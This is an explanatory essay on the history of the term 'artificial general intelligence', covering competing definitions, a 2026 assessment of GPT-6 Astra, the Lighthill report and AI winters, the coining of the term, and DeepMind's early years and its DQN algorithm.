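# How "AGI" went from academic taboo to business vocabulary

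## What "AGI" means and how a word's standing can be measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence that can handle roughly the full range of tasks humans can. The phrase dates from 1997, and for years afterwards researchers who said they wanted to build such a machine risked ridicule. Ben Goertzel, who said so early on, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

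Brockman did not say which definition he meant. Neither did Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who announced a few days later that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out the omission in both cases. The machines and the word's reputation both changed enormously between the years of ridicule and that briefing, and it is easy to confuse the effects of one change with those of the other. Separating them requires being clear about what people have meant by AGI and what would show that its reputation had changed.

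### Generality and level

AGI contrasts with narrow AI, which engineers build for one task or a small set of tasks, such as playing chess. Most surveys of AI researchers ask about a related concept, *human-level* (or *high-level*) *machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task as well as people. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives a common survey wording as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Another related term, *superintelligence*, means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. Researchers mostly treat it as a separate, later milestone than AGI, but the public often conflates the two, as Kahn (2026) observes in *Nvidia's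 Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*.

The confusion comes from treating breadth and level as one measurement. Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can attempt, and level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, but people could ask them almost anything. Musser draws this contrast while reporting the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. The argument is that predicting the next word well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that can do it well can also take on an open-ended set of other tasks.

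Whether to accept this depends on whether breadth alone is enough. In *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reply that it is not, because a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, has the breadth without the performance. The two groups could agree about everything the early models did and still disagree about whether to call them AGI.

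### Five definitions

In 1997 Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on military technology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. The comparison with the brain is awkward because, taken strictly, it excludes a machine that could do all of this work but was less complex than a brain. Morris and colleagues object that the comparison concerns how a machine works rather than what it can do, and modern language models perform well without learning the way people do.

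**Legg and Hutter, 2007.** Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy earlier definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

An agent, $\pi$, acts in an environment, $\mu$, which gives it rewards that depend on its actions. $V$ is the total reward the agent can expect there, and it has a fixed upper limit. The agent's score is the weighted sum of $V$ over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate (the set $E$). Simpler environments get more weight. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits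 to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) reports that Legg and Hutter offered this measure as a basis for any test of artificial general intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as purely theoretical and unable to evaluate real agents directly. The measure gives every agent a score, from the simplest reflex machine up to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which scores highest. It has no pass mark, and no point on the scale marks the human level. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter called limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition, so two agents that perform equally well count as equally intelligent under their measure, even if one uses far more energy. Other researchers treat efficiency as central to intelligence.

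**OpenAI's charter, 2018.** Here AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The unit is now work, and success is beating people at most of it. Morris and colleagues like the focus on results but raise two difficulties. Some abilities that belong to intelligence have no clear price, and a system may be able to do a job that law or custom never lets it do, in which case the economic value never appears. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, add that the wording treats unpaid or badly paid kinds of work as less important, which is a value judgement and not a technical finding. There is also the plain vagueness of "most". It could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, and these would give different dates. (OpenAI's contract with Microsoft later reportedly used a profit figure instead.)

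**Levels of AGI, 2023.** Morris and colleagues made breadth and level the two axes of a grid and placed known systems on it. Some of their examples:

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
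| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

Morris and colleagues put the calculator at level 0 only because they do not regard it as AI, so the chess program Stockfish is a clearer example of narrow superhuman ability. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks do not count, and a system that has demonstrated the ability does not need to be deployed. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent writers.

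Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most older uses of the term, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher. They did not supply a list of tasks or the share of them a system must pass, but they expected that share to be very high and probably below 100%.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It lists ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard map of human cognition built from a century of psychological test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and an AI that scores 100% is an AGI.

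GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5's scores varied widely across abilities. It earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, seven points for reasoning on unfamiliar problems, four for working memory, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, so newer systems have no official score.

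Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticizes the equal weights, with some justice. A system that could retain nothing from one session to the next might still score 90%, which most readers would take to mean "nearly there". This objection does not affect the rule that only 100% is AGI, but it weakens the use of the score as a measure of distance from AGI. A newer DeepMind framework, which Kahn describes, avoids the problem by requiring at least the median adult's performance in each of ten faculties, so that no strength can make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they measure human-level ability, not economic value, and that a score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore meet their definition of AGI but not the one in OpenAI's charter, or the reverse.

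### One system, three verdicts

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case if we count only what Astra itself did. Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But the AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, a stronger internal model generated the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it.

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) set the charter's wording beside the launch. The charter's criterion is whether a system outperforms people at most valuable work, so the relevant evidence is performance at work. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. These were among the best results any model had achieved, but they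 cannot show that the model meets the criterion. A score of 41.4% on a set of test tasks does not mean the model can do 41.4% of the work in the economy, and the announcement gives no scores for human workers on these tests. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing Goertzel could not do alone, only faster. Goertzel meant this as a reservation, but under an economic definition speed counts in the model's favour because it is worth money.

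The case is much better under *Levels of AGI*. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, which is far beyond the median skilled adult. There is now also some evidence that it can learn new skills, the requirement that was hardest for earlier models to meet. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, whose rules and goal the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. That result came from a setup that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps. Astra's best score was 99.9% with a setup of this kind and 62.7% with the standard one.

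"Competent AGI" seems a fair reading of this, though nobody can certify it without an agreed list of tasks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, and such failures would disprove the claim he was doubting, that Astra matches *all* human abilities. But the DeepMind standard requires only *most* cognitive tasks, so a system can meet it despite a few such failures.

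Astra is probably not AGI under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. No one has published a full score, so this judgement rests on its weakest ability, long-term memory. OpenAI describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work when a session outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. If such notes count as long-term memory, Astra might earn some of the ten points that GPT-5 missed. If they are a workaround, as Reynolds regards similar features in earlier models, Astra cannot score above 90%, which is short of AGI, however good it is at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to catch such workarounds, which favours not counting the notes as memory.

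So one model, on one body of evidence, comes out as unproven, as a plausible yes and as a probable no. Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on evidence from 2024 and 2025, taking the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based purely on task performance supported it. The DeepMind levels did not, since the models of the time sat at "Emerging". (Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and no second judge has repeated it.)

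The DeepMind verdict has arguably changed because the models improved, and they improved quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5, also from 2026, scored only 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The three verdicts on Astra, however, differ entirely because they use different definitions of AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to call Astra AGI even after the model's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

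### What counts as evidence about a word

A word has good standing when people can use it in front of colleagues, employers and investors without suffering for it. Nobody measures this directly, so historians of the term have to rely on surveys, counts of the word in research papers and company filings (the reports and prospectuses that US law requires companies to give investors), job titles, and people's memories.

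Surveys are the most systematic of these, since they put the same question to many researchers and can repeat it years later, but the answers depend heavily on phrasing. In the 2023 researcher forecasts that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers is 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds nearly equivalent, it is 2116. A forecast of when machines will reach some level is also weak evidence of whether the respondent would hire a colleague who talks about it, and someone who finds the subject embarrassing may not reply.

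Counting how often a term appears takes little effort, can cover decades and does not depend on anyone's memory. But a count includes mentions by people who reject the term. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, use the term on every page to argue against it, and a simple count would treat their paper as evidence of the term's popularity. They also warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people see a familiar term everywhere and assume that everyone means the same thing by it. They count at least eight senses of "generality" alone in the machine-learning literature.

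Company filings need even more caution, because lawyers draft them with liability in mind. Warning investors that AGI may never arrive is different from promising to build it. Raw totals rise whenever the field grows, so only the share of papers or filings that mention AGI is informative. Even a rising share may reflect better models more than a better reputation for the term. The most useful episodes for distinguishing these causes are those in which model quality or the term's reputation changed without the other, as when a company drops the term while its models keep improving.

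A job title or team name is harder to dismiss than a mention, because an employer is paying people to work under it. But titles exist only where an employer has already accepted the word, and a manager can rename a team without changing what it does. They are nearly useless for the early period, when what needs explaining is why researchers didn't discuss AGI. A taboo, meaning a subject that researchers avoid in public because raising it harms their reputation or loses them jobs or funding, leaves few documents. A lack of documents might mean that people were afraid to discuss AGI, but it might equally mean that they had thought about it and found it hopeless or dull.

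Only the people involved can say which it was, so histories of AGI rely heavily on recollection, which is the weakest kind of evidence. Pioneers who recall being mocked are also saying that they were right and the mockers wrong, and harsher mockery makes them look better. Goertzel's "nutcase" remark may be accurate, but he made it in 2026, about the 1990s, and he is known for having championed AGI.

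Others remember the word differently. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal at a time when chess programs were absorbing attention. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI in those years, calls it "a pejorative", a way of implying that everybody else's research was trivial. Her account reverses Goertzel's, in which the people who wanted thinking machines were the ones being insulted. Both accounts could be true, even of the same conference. A memory deserves more weight when it embarrasses the person who offers it, but papers, calls for submissions and grant decisions from the time are better evidence than either account where they survive.

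## Before 2010: why researchers avoided the goal and how the term was coined

The founders of AI set out to build machines with the general abilities of a person. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College and gave the field its name. Their proposal started from the conjecture, quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, that people could describe intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Voss and Jovanović (2023) write in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that McCarthy expected to succeed within a few months. This is a little unfair, because the proposal promised only a significant advance on one or more problems in a summer. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were less careful. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty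 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

### The Lighthill report

By 1972 the chess deadline had passed. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion, so he asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), in 1973.

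Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Some researchers wanted advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Others used computers to model the brain and nervous system. He called a third category "Building Robots", meaning any program or device that mimics human abilities, such as conversation or common-sense problem solving, without taking over a useful job. Supporters defended this work as a bridge between automation and brain science. Lighthill thought that automation and brain modelling had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped, but that the bridge was failing. Without it, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

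Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program reasons by combining stored facts three at a time. Ten facts give 120 combinations, and a thousand give about 166 million. A method that works in a toy world of coloured blocks can become hopeless in a larger one, and a faster computer helps much less than one might expect. The programs that worked did so because people had supplied knowledge to guide the search. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, worked fairly well because its designers had built in a great deal of chemistry. The best chess programs played like a county club player, and even that depended on formulas people had devised for judging positions. Lighthill found the evidence somewhat encouraging for specialised programs but "wholly discouraging" for general-purpose ones.

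Lighthill was also reacting to promises from scientists he described as able and respected. They had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested comparing such forecasts with how earlier ones had turned out. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century, and they were right.

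Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too fast and had consulted too few specialists. The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found some support for this complaint in the archives. He found that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, and that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. But Agar also found that Michie had drawn almost the same map of the field in 1964, with a question mark on the bridge. And some of the people the council invited to comment sided with Lighthill, including Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in Michie's own department. Longuet-Higgins valued AI as a tool for understanding the mind, not as a pursuit in itself. In his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for the work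 he wanted to defend, according to Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*.

Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly as a result of the survey. Agar says only that people have considered it a major cause of the slowdown. Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left the spending decisions to the council. Disappointment had set in earlier in the United States, where a 1966 review by the National Academy of Sciences concluded that enormous sums spent on machine translation had produced very little of use.

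These years were the first "AI winter", the field's name for a period when money and interest collapse. The second followed a boom in the 1980s, when companies sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Attendance at AI conferences soared and start-ups multiplied, and then the customers lost patience. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a Wall Street Journal headline from July 1990 that reported "Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks" in the American industry. (Accounts that speak of a single AI winter can therefore mean different decades. Singularity Weblog's *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter* puts it in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Musser in the 1990s.)

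The first AI winter fits the description of a reaction to promises of thinking machines much better than the second, though histories of AGI tend to describe both that way. The second followed the overselling of expert systems, which were narrow products built on the kind of detailed specialist knowledge that Lighthill recommended. Researchers could reasonably have concluded from the 1980s that hype was dangerous whatever it was about. But general intelligence was the field's most conspicuous source of hype, so its reputation suffered.

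### How the penalty worked

Lighthill predicted that if the bridge research kept missing its stated aims, it would lose first prestige and then funding, while work tied to an application would gain both. A grants committee would have reason to behave this way. After three years, its members can check whether a program reads typed characters, but they have no comparable way to check whether another program has come a tenth of the way to general intelligence.

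Peer reviewers face the same difficulty, so even one who is sympathetic to the goal could reject a paper on it. Voss and Jovanović point out that an early general system will do badly on tests designed for narrow ones, so its builders have nothing impressive to publish. Researchers who need results soon will be tempted to work out a solution to the test themselves instead of building a system that can learn to solve it. Peter Voss has spent much of his career trying to build AGI and has an interest in this explanation, but the reasoning is sound. The way researchers divided up the subject probably made matters worse. A 1996 survey by the computer scientist Jon Doyle and colleagues split AI into ten areas, none of which was general intelligence. The nearest was perhaps "cognitive modeling", which included building integrated systems that reproduce features of human thought.

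There is less evidence about jobs, and the clearest case is Michie's. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote with evident satisfaction that the atmosphere his report created had allowed Edinburgh to reorganise, with its main AI work going well "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Michie took early retirement that year. His unfashionable ambition may have been partly responsible, but he could have fallen out of favour at Edinburgh even if he had worked on something else. Bushell describes quarrels in the department over administrative duties and access to computers, and according to a history that Agar cites, other departments, burdened with teaching, resented a group that had so much publicity and so little teaching to do.

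Self-censorship is better documented. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher who had worked on AI since the 1960s, complained that concern for respectability had had a "stultifying effect" on some colleagues. In a passage that the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, Nilsson recalled them saying that AI had now made solid progress and "let us not risk losing our respectability". He thought one result was a shift from trying to mechanise human thought to writing programs that assist it. In 2005 John Markoff reported in The New York Times that, at AI's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers".

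The cautious researchers were arguably right. Loose forecasts had lost the field money and credibility, often hurting people who had not made them. Lighthill noted that most researchers had never expected as much as the publicised claims promised, and were embarrassed when those claims failed. Narrow work also produced results. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, some thirty years after Simon and Newell's deadline. The blog New Savanna gives a reason for the narrowing other than fear: seeing, speaking and reasoning all turned out to need very detailed procedures, and researchers could accumulate enough detail only by staying in one domain.

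In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that human-level intelligence had attracted most researchers to the field throughout its first sixty years, and that they had not reached it because it was very hard. If Brooks is right, researchers still wanted to reach that goal while they worked on more tractable problems, and the taboo mainly affected what they would say in public or write in grant applications. This is a smaller effect than the pioneers of AGI tend to describe, but it could still matter, because students choosing a thesis topic see researchers' applications and published papers, not their private hopes.

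### Nilsson's dissent

In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson recalled that AI had begun with the aim of general problem-solving ability and had then shifted to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in one area. He believed that the field was about to return to its original aim. He suggested that future general systems would use the specialised programs as tools, much as people do, so the decades of narrow work would still be useful.

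Ten years later the turn had not come, and Nilsson took up the subject again in the article "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". According to the article's central passage, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do to pass, and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. Nilsson suggested taking the jobs from an existing public list.

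This directly addressed the grants committee's problem by giving a distant goal a score that could rise year by year. Nilsson saw that engineers could raise the score by writing a separate program for every occupation, which would produce a great deal of automation but no general intelligence. He therefore argued for building general systems that people could educate for any of these jobs. A group of AGI researchers later adopted his formulation as the one high-level goal they could agree on. OpenAI's charter uses a similar yardstick when it refers to most economically valuable work.

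Both articles appeared in AI Magazine, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for the field, publishes for its members. Nilsson was a former president of the society, and by 2005 he had retired from his Stanford chair. So at least someone with his reputation who no longer needed a job could discuss the goal openly. Outside the universities, people could also raise money for it. *A.I. Gone Awry*, a sceptical 2006 essay by Kassan, begins with a company whose founders announced in March 2005 that they would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. Newspapers across the United States carried the story. The essay's subtitle calls the quest futile, which was not an unusual opinion at the time.

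### Who coined the term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in a paper about weapons. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, defined the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which accompanied a poster at a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns self-replicating factories that build things atom by atom. Gubrud feared that two rival powers with such factories could double their arsenals again and again within hours, so each would feel pressure to start first.

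Gubrud mentioned artificial general intelligence alongside nanotechnology in the abstract, and in a later section he treated AI as a second route to the same danger. He argued that people, rather than materials or technology, had limited the scale of war and industry, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist orders. A machine that could replace the human brain in any phase of production or combat would remove that limit. Computers had already replaced brains in many kinds of work by 1997, so he needed a phrase for something broader than existing software. He does not seem to have meant it as a name for others to adopt, since he also wrote "advanced artificial intelligence" for much the same thing. He was a student of arms control, so he had no reputation in AI to lose by using either phrase.

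The term AI researchers use today has a separate origin. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Goertzel says he knew this title was too controversial and emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had previously worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but came to think it was better than the alternatives.

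One alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using in nearly the same sense. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the builders of existing systems. They also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim, which Goertzel attributes to John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really does have one. "AGI" avoided both problems. It also recalled the "g factor" of general intelligence that psychologists associate with IQ tests. Goertzel still had doubts about all three words in the term. He doubted "general", for example, because no real system can be good at everything.

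Joanna Bryson remembers the term as belittling everyone else's research. Goertzel says he recognised at the time that calling the book "Real AI" would have implied that the rest of the field was working on something unreal, so he changed the title. His account makes Bryson's memory more plausible, without making his own memory of mockery less so.

A document from the time supports the outline of Goertzel's story. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes the chapter as due to appear in "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence", edited by Goertzel and Pennachin. Evidently the new phrase was at first a subtitle and later replaced the old title. The chapter's copyright line also supports the date, though it does not show in which month Legg suggested the phrase.

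It is unclear who coined the term. Voss and Jovanović say that three of the book's contributors, Goertzel, Legg and Voss, coined it in 2002. Goertzel credits Legg alone, and his account deserves more weight because he had the most to gain from claiming a share of the credit. The two accounts may not conflict if Voss was among the friends who discussed the book's title and counts that discussion as the coining.

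Nobody involved seems to have known about Gubrud. Goertzel writes that someone pointed out the 1997 paper to him a few years later, and that he and Gubrud had been living near each other in the Washington area but had never met. Gubrud used the term first, but its later use comes from Legg's suggestion.

### A book, a conference and a journal

Published accounts disagree about what happened next, mostly because Goertzel got some dates wrong in a 2011 post. He wrote that *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in 2005, but the book's copyright date is 2007, the year that Voss and Jovanović also give. Contributors who had finished their chapters in 2002 therefore waited about five years to see them in print. The group had already met under the new name in 2006, when Goertzel and others held a workshop on AGI near Washington. Its proceedings appeared in 2007.

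The first full conference, AGI-08, took place at the University of Memphis in March 2008. Goertzel recalls that Gubrud came to "the Second AGI Conference in 2010", but the proceedings place the second conference in Arlington, Virginia, in 2009 and the third in Lugano, Switzerland, in 2010. Goertzel tells the story as one of two neighbours in the Washington area finally meeting, so he almost certainly means Arlington and has the year wrong. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published its first issue in 2009.

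With a conference and a journal, people could work openly on general intelligence and publish without first persuading a reviewer from an established area. But the community was small, and the same few people did much of the work. Goertzel and the computer scientist Pei Wang edited the proceedings of the 2006 workshop and, with Stan Franklin, those of the first conference. A publication there counted for little with a hiring committee that had never heard of the venue or did not respect it. At first, the conference and journal probably did little for the term's reputation outside that community.

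Legg's memories of these years resemble Goertzel's. He told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe". He has also said that he left the term, which he had suggested himself, out of his doctoral thesis because it was too controversial. This is more useful evidence than a general memory of mockery because it describes something he did. It is also slightly puzzling, since he submitted the thesis in 2008 under the title *Machine Super Intelligence*, which was itself likely to attract attention. Possibly his examiners could accept a mathematical study of very intelligent machines more easily than a term associated with a particular group. If so, some of the stigma came from that association and not from the ambition the term described.

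### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008, while the AGI community was holding its first conferences, AAAI president Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. The 25 participants were prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. The participant list in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes none of the organisers of the AGI conferences. The panel's terms of reference referred to machines that might reach "human-level" abilities or surpass human intelligence, and its interim report does not use the term AGI.

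The participants discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The location was symbolic because molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, to agree on precautions for this new technique for altering genes. Horvitz and Selman (2009) said in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the two meetings were otherwise different. The biologists had faced a sudden and urgent problem, while AI had made steady progress that its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

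One of the panel's three groups dealt with popular hopes and fears about advanced AI. It considered an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which design better ones still. Horvitz and Selman report overall scepticism about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. It also suggested focusing on shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI.

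The 2009 panel was sceptical, but it did not conclude that human-level AI was impossible. Participants agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely one was. The interim report gives no probabilities and no argument for the panel's scepticism.

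Horvitz and Selman presented the subject as one that outsiders had forced on the field. They mentioned science fiction, Kurzweil's writings and a forthcoming film, and said that some panelists thought non-experts had created the sense of urgency. Selman later recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panelists had felt AI deserved careful study but no urgent action, and that they had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped".

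## 2010 to 2018: DeepMind and OpenAI state the goal openly

In August 2010, eighteen months after the Asilomar meeting, Demis Hassabis told an interviewer that he planned to build an AGI system. He had been a chess prodigy and video game designer, and was then a neuroscientist at University College London. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he says he took a doctorate in neuroscience because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". He was interested in the brain's algorithms rather than its wiring. One example was whatever takes a person from seeing an image to an abstract idea such as a city. He thought building AGI by copying the brain's structure would take at least fifty years.

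Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel, was a postdoctoral researcher in the same unit and had also started to use it in academic settings. His March 2010 seminar at Oxford would offer design insights for artificial general intelligence, according to its abstract, Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). Legg had also been thinking about how to fund the work. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a blog post in which he criticised the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with dangerous AI, for betting on one centrally coordinated design. He preferred "a kind of AGI VC company" that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that made no progress.

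Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and looked for money among people who already took AGI seriously. That August, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual conference. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists Hassabis's talk, subtitled "a new approach to AGI", Legg's on universal measures of intelligence, and one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley investor, was one of the institute's main donors.

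### The pitch to investors

Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. He had prepared for a year, and instead of describing his company he talked about chess, and about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. (Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype whom some accounts also credit with starting DeepMind, says in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%.)

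DeepMind's business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalls that "people were quite confused" and says that "solve intelligence" meant building AGI. This is another pioneer's memory of being misunderstood, told after he had won a Nobel Prize, but the 2010 interview and conference talk confirm that he stated the aim at the time.

Private money freed DeepMind's founders from grant committees, which needed progress they could check. A venture investor can lose money on nine companies and still do well if the tenth succeeds, so a goal that most experts think remote may be worth a $2 million investment. The investors' names also impressed academics. Larry Wasserman, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, wrote in 2012 that Shane Legg's plan to build a system that thinks had sounded crazy until Legg listed the famous billionaires who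 had invested in it.

DeepMind was more guarded with the general public. In January 2014 its website was a single page about "general-purpose learning algorithms" for simulations, e-commerce and games, according to Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind*. A visitor could have taken the company for a software supplier. The founders apparently used the term AGI only with people who already knew it.

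### Atari and Go

DeepMind used games to measure progress because they provided what Nilsson had wanted from his employment test, a score that could rise year by year. A program could also practise them endlessly without harming anyone. The team started with Pong, the simplest of the old Atari games. Its program received the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen but was not told where the ball was. For months (Hassabis says it felt like six but may have been two), it lost 21–0 to the game's built-in opponent while the company's money ran down. Then it won a point, and soon it won whole games.

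The program, called a deep Q-network or DQN, used a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future score it could expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training pushed each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward the program just received, $s'$ is the situation it now faces, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The second term is the program's estimate of the best it can do from there. Over many games, credit for a point therefore spreads back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

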